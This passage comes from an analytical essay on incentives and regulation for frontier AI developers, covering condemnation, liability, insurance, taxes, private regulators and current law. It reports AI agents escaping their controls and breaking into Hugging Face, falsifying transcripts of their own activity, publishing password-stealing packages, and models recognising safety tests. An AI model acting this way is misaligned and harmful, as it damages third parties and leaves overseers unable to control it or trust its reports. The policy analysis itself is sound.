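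Later that month, Lotz reports, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one of them got around security measures and reached the internet without authorization. On 28 September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

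These were larger sacrifices than an apology or a new policy document, and they came after two months of bad publicity. But a more immediate event could explain each of them. In the first case a model had escaped its controls, and in the second researchers had warned about a model's unauthorized behaviour. Staff can give a safety warning without condemning anyone, just as an engineer can report a crack in a bridge to managers she respects and expects to fix it.

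OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. A business that lets an AI system use its email and accounts needs the system to stay within its instructions, and may not buy one that doesn't. Public anger over the Hugging Face break-in could still have influenced the decision, because a second serious break-in would have been much harder to excuse as bad luck. Since OpenAI imposed both restrictions on itself, it could decide when to lift them.

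### The White House accord

On 29 September, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists its four requirements. Each company should have internal controls, including some to stop its models from hacking by accident, and a team to check that the controls work. It should also hire an independent outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

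The accord responds directly to the summer's break-ins, but it is not legally enforceable, so public condemnation is the main penalty for breaking it. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves.

A public promise can make later condemnation more effective, because critics can hold a company to its own words if they can tell when it has broken them. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, the agreement does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and both claim to have kept their word. An AI auditor that needs its client's next contract, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, also has a reason to be lenient, even if it is called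 independent.

Several competitors signed the accord together, which helps because a company has less to fear from spending money on audits if its rivals have promised to do the same. But the heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting without signing, and foreign developers were not part of it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have much the same access as employees. He had promised this before the accord, so the accord was at most part of the reason.

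### After the share sale

In October, somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. One of the company's main lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the Chinese edition of a UA.News article on the slowdown, summarizes Semafor's reporting on these events. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The leak seems to have quickly changed the company's position on overriding state laws. But lobbying positions are easy to change again, and voters rarely see the later drafts.

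Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and announced the training delay eleven days later. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, English edition, 2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for only part of the delay.

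Lotz also reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to give people some time to study the model before it helps build the next one. Like the delay, the waiting period is an experiment that the company can end.

Condemnation is one of several possible explanations for all this. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom UA.News cites, argues that slower development suits the developers financially, because each new model costs far more than the last and investors can see a path to profit more easily if the spending slows. An article in The National suggests that developers want common rules partly because no company wants to be the only one to hold back. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain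 rules that would hurt its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI regulation in public and mostly distrust the companies.

Anthropic's computing contracts gave it a financial reason not to pause training. According to Common Dreams, the company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year, or $4.8 billion every six weeks, whether or not the company trains a new model. It can still use much of the computing power to serve customers and do other research, so a six-week delay costs much less than that. But with such large fixed payments, a long pause will be very expensive, even if the company's managers feel ashamed.

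Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced. An event study could not isolate the effect of the delay, because on the same day a broker began recommending the shares and an index provider added them to a widely followed index. Investors at least did not panic at the prospect of slower progress. The share price cannot be used to judge how investors reacted to the summer's scandals, because the company was still private then.

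None of these episodes allows a comparison like the one Johnson made with OSHA's penalty cutoff. All the large developers faced criticism at once, while their models were becoming more capable and lawmakers were considering new rules. The timing is consistent with condemnation having sped up some disclosures and made voluntary restraint easier to defend to investors, but also with the developers having mostly reacted to their own alarming test results.

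It is also unclear whether development has slowed. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. A few weeks before the company announced its delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI explained much of the increase. Because METR compared the pace with the previous year, its estimate might not show a modest slowdown since September. But anyone judging condemnation by its results would have to account for the faster pace METR estimated after months of criticism.

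Hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but it gave no numbers and didn't say who would enforce the limits. If the companies did agree on numbers, acting on them together might still be illegal, because competitors who agree to slow down may be forming a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Competition law could therefore discourage the companies from coordinating restraint, even if campaigners shamed the whole industry into it.

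## Would incentive-based rules work on frontier AI developers?

A frontier AI developer that slows down alone may lose business, and developers that agree to slow down together may break competition law. They would face both problems even if everyone in the industry were conscientious. Many critics therefore think that developers are reckless because of their incentives, not out of malice, and that different rules would change their behavior.

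People may need an incentive even to avoid human extinction. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that knowing about the danger would not reliably stop people from deploying a dangerous system. The risk to one person can be small compared with what she gains, and refusing may achieve little if somebody else will go ahead. Suppose an executive thinks that releasing a model adds one chance in 10,000 of killing everyone. She might accept that risk to herself in return for a fortune, but across eight billion people it amounts to 800,000 expected deaths.

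*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents similar reasoning but describes it as a somewhat overdone explanation. If the people running these companies act mainly from ambition or conviction instead, a fine will change their behaviour less than the formulas predict.

### Making developers pay for harm

The simplest proposal is to make developers compensate the people they harm. An editorial in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, explains that a victim generally has to show the company knew or should have known about the danger. (The editorial apparently first ran in the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The editorial suggests that state legislatures could hold AI companies to a higher standard, such as the strict liability that already applies to storing toxic chemicals or keeping a tiger. Under strict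 liability, a company would have to compensate victims however careful it had been.

Strict liability would also make a developer's intentions irrelevant to compensation. Zephyr Teachout, a legal expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), complains that many people treat OpenAI's statements that it never intended harm as settling the matter.

The law professor Danielle Citron expects that developers facing strict liability might slow down to work out how to operate safely, or change course if they could not. In *Responsabilidad objetiva para los ejecutivos del sector de la IA*, she compares them with Meta, which had to pay $942 million in New Mexico over harm to children. She calculates that similar penalties in every state could have reached about $50 billion. More than 40 states instead settled for about $17 billion, even though they had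 sympathetic victims and a whistleblower's testimony. Meta will pay the full amount only if its competitors accept similar changes.

Victims of AI may have more trouble proving their cases. If a criminal used three companies' models to plan a fraud, it may be impossible to establish which one made the difference. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Lagodinsky and Vogelezang (2026) say in *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* that this leaves victims with an almost hopeless burden of proof. Lagodinsky is a member of the European Parliament who wants new liability rules for chatbots.

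### Insurers as inspectors

A developer that expects large claims has a reason to buy insurance, and the insurer then has a reason to check how careful the developer is. But an insured developer has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's checks increase care more than the coverage reduces it. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund the research.

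Trout thinks insurers could do most good with rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers already punish ordinary faults. A chatbot that invents refund policies loses sales, so its maker has every reason to fix it, but few customers will pay more for a chatbot that is slightly less likely to help a terrorist. He identifies several reasons why frontier developers probably take too little care over such dangers:

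- They are racing for market share, and work on remote risks wins them few customers.
- Safety research can cost a lot at the outset, and competitors can copy the results.
- One developer's accident could ruin the reputation of them all, as the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 damaged the whole nuclear industry, so each bears only part of the cost of its own carelessness.
- Many are young companies with optimistic founders, who tend to underestimate disasters that have not happened yet.

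Trout was surprised to find that the judgment-proof problem was not the main one. He estimated that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. In 2025, a sudden claim of that size might have bankrupted Anthropic, but not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so it could probably pay too. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That isn't evidence, but if he is right, a $20 billion fine might not deter them much either, and the benefit of insurance would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

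Insurers will inspect developers only if they stand to lose enough money. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report in the *Hindustan Times*, says specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. But the reinsurer Munich Re's cover for errors by AI models has limits of up to $50 million, and the head of another AI insurer said cover in the billions "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". These insurers hope to fill the gap, so they have an interest in describing it as large.

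Suppose a thorough inspection costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. An insurer with $50 million at stake saves $500,000 on average, so it won't pay for the inspection, but an insurer with $20 billion at stake saves $200 million. Small policies can still be useful, because insurers often run simulations before selling them, which gives investors and regulators something like an outside audit. But an insurer would find it hard to justify searching for rare and obscure dangers.

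Trout therefore wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes. He would prefer the main developers to share one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and would have a reason to object if one of them neglected safety. Letting developers own their inspector carries a risk, since the pollution auditors in Gujarat were lenient because the factories paid them. The risk should be smaller with a mutual, because the factories did not have to pay for one another's pollution. But the developers who own the mutual could still all be careless, especially if they all make the same mistake.

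An insurer must also be able to estimate the risk. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, recall that Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company encouraged people in Philadelphia to build with brick, and that American insurers founded an institute for road safety in 1959, nearly a decade before the federal government acted. Those insurers had many fires and crashes to learn from, but no insurer has a record of AI catastrophes. Trout and colleagues, whose company's business is supplying models of this risk, admit that good ones are missing.

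### When developers don't know their own risk

Insurers and regulators would both benefit if developers revealed how dangerous their systems are. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Fryer calls asymmetric information the basic challenge of regulation. Fryer would offer developers a menu like the one described earlier, in which they could either open themselves fully to a certified auditor or accept strict liability.

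Such a menu separates safe developers from dangerous ones only if each knows which kind it is. A developer that trains a new model may not find out for months what the model can do. In the earlier example, the audit cost a safe firm $1 million and a risky one $41 million, and liability cost them $2 million and $20 million. Let q be the chance, in the developer's own opinion, that its system has a serious hazard, and suppose that the penalty for hiding a hazard applies even if the developer did not know about it. In millions of dollars, the audit costs

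1 + 40q

and liability costs

2 + 18q

The two are equal when q is about 4.5 percent. A developer that is 90 percent sure its system is safe would therefore choose liability. An overconfident developer with a dangerous system would choose the audit. The menu would sort developers by how worried they are, and the worried ones may well be more careful.

A regulator could excuse developers that honestly did not know about a hazard, but that would give developers a reason not to look for hazards. She might do better to use the menu only for dangers that developers can already measure, such as weak security around their models, and to require developers to investigate the rest.

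### Taxing a harm that people disagree about

A government that can't rely on lawsuits could tax developers for the harm they cause to others (a Pigouvian tax). In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show why this may fail even if the government is willing to set the tax high enough. Developers and regulators disagree about the risks, and a regulator can't see what a developer really believes.

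Suppose a model would earn its developer $5 billion. The regulator thinks the model has a 10 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and the developer thinks the chance is 1 percent. If the tax equals the harm that occurs, the developer expects to pay $1 billion and releases the model, although the regulator expects $10 billion of harm. The regulator could multiply the tax by ten to make up for the developer's optimism. But if the developer secretly agreed with the regulator about the risk, it would then expect to pay $100 billion, and it would abandon even a model that would earn it $50 billion.

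Charging $10 billion before the release avoids this difficulty, because the developer's opinion no longer affects the bill, but it can still lead to too much testing on the public. In the model that Guerreiro and colleagues use, an optimistic developer expects a trial to reassure the regulator, who would then lower the charge. Suppose a trial would cause $6 billion of expected harm, and a good result would permit a release worth $10 billion net of any remaining harm. The regulator puts the chance of a good result at 50 percent, so she values the trial at $5 billion, which is less than the harm, and thinks it should not happen. The developer puts the chance at 90 percent and values the trial at $9 billion, so it pays a $6 billion charge and goes ahead.

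Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator control releases directly, in two stages. She first approves the release of an AI system or requires a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, she lets the developer release the system widely or makes the developer withdraw it. She acts on her own estimate of the harm, so she doesn't need to know the developer's. Financial regulators in more than 50 places have adopted trials of this kind since 2015, and Anthropic chose a restricted release for its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

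The number of users in the trial matters. In the model, the chance that a trial reveals anything useful is

(m / k)^a

where m is the number of users, k is the number needed to be certain of learning something, and a is below 1. If k is one million and a is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has a 10 percent chance of being informative, and one with 250,000 users has a 50 percent chance. Small trials are therefore fairly good value, and they do little damage, because the model assumes that harm to outsiders rises in proportion to the number of users.

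That assumption is more reasonable for a social media feed than for a system that can break into computers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, with no customer using them. The scheme also works only if the regulator can withdraw a system after a bad trial, which she can't do if thieves have copied it. And it depends on her judgment, so a regulator who is badly wrong about the risk, or whom the industry has won over, will make the wrong decision at both stages.

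### Keeping private regulators awake

Governments may not have the staff to judge each model themselves. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set safety targets and license private companies to enforce them. Each developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the targets.

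A government can control how private regulators earn their money, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when companies copy whatever has paid best, to study how a government might do this. The paper's full title says that "vigilant incentives" help markets of private regulators improve safety.

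An example shows why a private regulator's vigilance depends on how the government pays it. Suppose the regulator can spend $4 million a year on a team that detects every violation. Developers know whether their regulator has such a team, and they break the rules only if it doesn't. The government could pay $10 million for each violation the regulator finds. Or it could pay $10 million a year and take the money back if it later discovers that the regulator missed a violation. It discovers a miss half the time. The table shows the regulator's average profit.

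| | Regulator with a team | Regulator without a team |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for each violation found | −$4 million | $0 |
| Yearly payment, lost after a missed violation | $6 million | $5 million |

Under the first scheme, a good regulator loses money because its clients behave and it finds no violations. Under the second, it does slightly better than a lazy one. But if the government discovered only three missed violations in ten, the lazy regulator would earn $7 million and again do better than the good one. Hiring private regulators reduces how much the government must know about AI, but the government still needs some ability to detect what they miss, as the engineers in Gujarat did when they repeated the auditors' readings.

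### Paying for safety work

In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that American politicians are more likely to approve rewards than charges or penalties. He suggests tax credits for safety research, discounts for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government contracts, and a presidential medal. He models the credits on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which led companies to develop hundreds of drugs for rare diseases they had neglected.

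Arbel, a law professor, wants to change what developers spend their money on; he isn't worried that they have too little. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time, and he says the team received 1 or 2 percent. A credit might persuade a research director to assign the next group of engineers to safety instead of a new product.

A tax credit for safety research might pay for work that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $900 million on safety research, and a 20 percent credit leads it to spend $1 billion instead. Taxpayers then pay $200 million for $100 million of extra research. A credit that applied only to the increase would cost $20 million.

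Officials would also have to decide what counts as safety. Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection, because scores on many safety tests rise when a model becomes more capable. He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability and would be foolish to risk their reputations by diverting a modest subsidy to it. But a developer might only have to relabel work it was already doing. Making a chatbot invent fewer facts improves both its safety and its sales, so a developer could honestly claim the credit without doing any more safety work than before.

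Arbel thinks prestige is harder to game than money. He points out that workplaces in a voluntary OSHA scheme, which get a flag and a listing on the agency's website, have injury rates about half those of their industries. But safe workplaces are more likely to join, so the scheme may account for little of the difference. A medal for safety research would at least cost little, and researchers who compete for citations and prizes might want one, but having to revoke it could embarrass a president.

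### What the law requires so far

By December 2026, American states and the European Union had laid some of the groundwork for these schemes but adopted few of the strong incentives. On 9 September, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register and avoid conflicts of interest. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors. The registration rule was due to apply from January 2029, but on 18 September the governor ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year.

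Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, although the sponsor of AB 1405 said the state could not expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One of the laws allows an audit to help reduce a company's liability, which resembles a mild version of Fryer's choice. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software trade association objected that separate state rules would add to the confusion.

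A 2025 California law, SB 53, already required the largest developers to report some safety incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that under this law, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. The law's category for catastrophic risk covers only harm involving 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would often not have to report an agent that escapes from its test environment and attacks another company. In a September order, the governor asked officials to recommend a wider definition.

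New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. A short deadline helps other companies protect themselves, but the only reason it adds for a developer to avoid an incident is the embarrassment of reporting it.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Fryer mentions its maximum of 7 percent of a company's global revenue, which applies to banned uses of AI. For makers of general-purpose models, the limit is 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $60 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.8 billion.

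Suppose a new model would earn the company an extra $1 billion in profit each month, and skipping some required safety work would let it release the model a month sooner. By Becker's reasoning, the maximum fine deters the company only if the chance of paying it is above 56 percent. If skipping the work saves three months, the company gains $3 billion and comes out ahead even if the fine is certain. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which may worry a developer more because it would lose sales for as long as the order lasted, as Wells Fargo did under its growth limit.

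The Commission can punish only what it finds out about. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which it defines to cover deaths, damage to critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Property seems to mean physical objects, so a computer break-in may not qualify. The Commission's guidelines say that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but they aren't binding. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in, but not about a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords.

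LawAI suggests rewarding developers for reporting by protecting them from sanctions, as aviation does. This could help, just as staff at the Sydney nursing home began to report falls once nobody blamed them. But complete protection would remove the deterrent effect of a fine, so the Commission would have to decide whether it needs reports or deterrence more.

### Tests that a model can recognize

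All of these rules depend to some extent on measuring how dangerous a model is before it does any harm. An insurer uses the measurement to set a premium, and an auditor uses it to decide whether a developer has told the truth. If the measurement is inaccurate, even a well-designed incentive will encourage the wrong behavior.

Factories in Gujarat could run their filters only on the day the auditor came. Volkswagen went further by installing software that recognized an official emissions test and reduced the car's pollution during it. An AI model might behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Training rewards a model for giving acceptable answers, and a model that can tell a test from real use may learn to give them mainly in tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. This doesn't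 prove that the model would have acted worse if it hadn't suspected a test, but it makes a good result harder to interpret.

Test records may also be unreliable. LawAI notes that some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in falsified the transcripts of their own activity. An inspector who read only those transcripts would have been like a bank examiner relying on documents from the person committing the fraud.

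Poor tests would undermine Fryer's menu in particular. If models behave well during tests, auditors will catch fewer hidden hazards, and the expected penalty for hiding one will fall. A risky developer may then declare itself safe, just as it would if lobbying had reduced the penalty.

Linking money to test results could also make the tests less reliable. A developer that will lose a tax credit if its model fails has a reason to keep adjusting the model until it passes, and some of those adjustments may teach the model to recognize the test. Regulators can keep their tests secret, copy real tasks closely, and check how models behave in ordinary use. They could also pay testers for accuracy, but that was possible in Gujarat because an engineer could measure the same chimney again, and there is no similar measurement for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

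### Harm that nobody can repay

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) introduces the gambles that AI developers may be taking with other people's lives through a story about a taxi stopped at a rising bridge. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree. Threatening to fine the driver after a fatal crash would be useless, because he would be dead too. The same objection applies to any rule that makes a developer pay after an irreversible catastrophe.

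A fine for every driver who tries the jump and lands safely would work much better. In the same way, courts could impose punitive damages after a near miss, set high enough to reflect the disaster that might have happened. If q is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would do and n is the yearly chance of a near miss, the right amount for each near miss is

qH / n

If a developer's work carries a 0.1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm in a year, the expected harm is $10 billion. If there is also a 50 percent chance of a near miss that year, the court should charge $20 billion for it. At a 5 percent chance, the charge should be $200 billion, which few companies could pay. Punishing near misses therefore works best for dangers that often produce them. It also depends on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes. Trout similarly assumes that preventing lesser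 catastrophes should reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated.

These damages would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses, whereas LawAI wants to protect those who report them. A law could impose the damages and still encourage reporting if it penalized concealment much more heavily. If a developer thinks that one in four hidden near misses will come to light, the penalty for hiding one has to be more than four times what the developer would pay if it reported it.

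An advantage of compulsory insurance is that developers pay the premium before a disaster happens. But a commercial insurer will charge only for losses it might have to pay, and it would pay nothing after human extinction. Trout has suggested that the government could insure against disasters too large for the market and charge developers a premium, which he acknowledges would in effect be a tax. In the example, the premium would be $10 billion a year. A large developer could afford that, although it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

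Someone would have to choose the 0.1 percent figure. If the industry persuaded officials to use 0.01 percent instead, the premium would fall by $9 billion a year, to $1 billion. According to the editorial in DT Next, AI companies have raised more than $100 million to lobby and campaign against stricter regulation, far less than they would save each year.

The remaining option is to require approval in advance. The editorial proposes a federal commission to license new models and test them before release, as governments do with planes and medicines. Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage scheme is a version of this. But approval before release may come too late, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. To cover such a model, a regulator would have to approve its training or internal use.

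Approval also gives officials a lot of power. The Common Dreams opinion article *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* accepts that sensible regulation would be desirable but doubts that any appointee of the current administration would improve matters. It prefers lawsuits and prosecutions by the states, including possible prison sentences for executives. Prison may frighten an executive whose company can easily afford a fine, but like a fine, it comes only after the harm. A licensing official would have to rely on the same imperfect tests as everyone else, but if she distrusted a result, she could refuse permission until the developer produced a better one.
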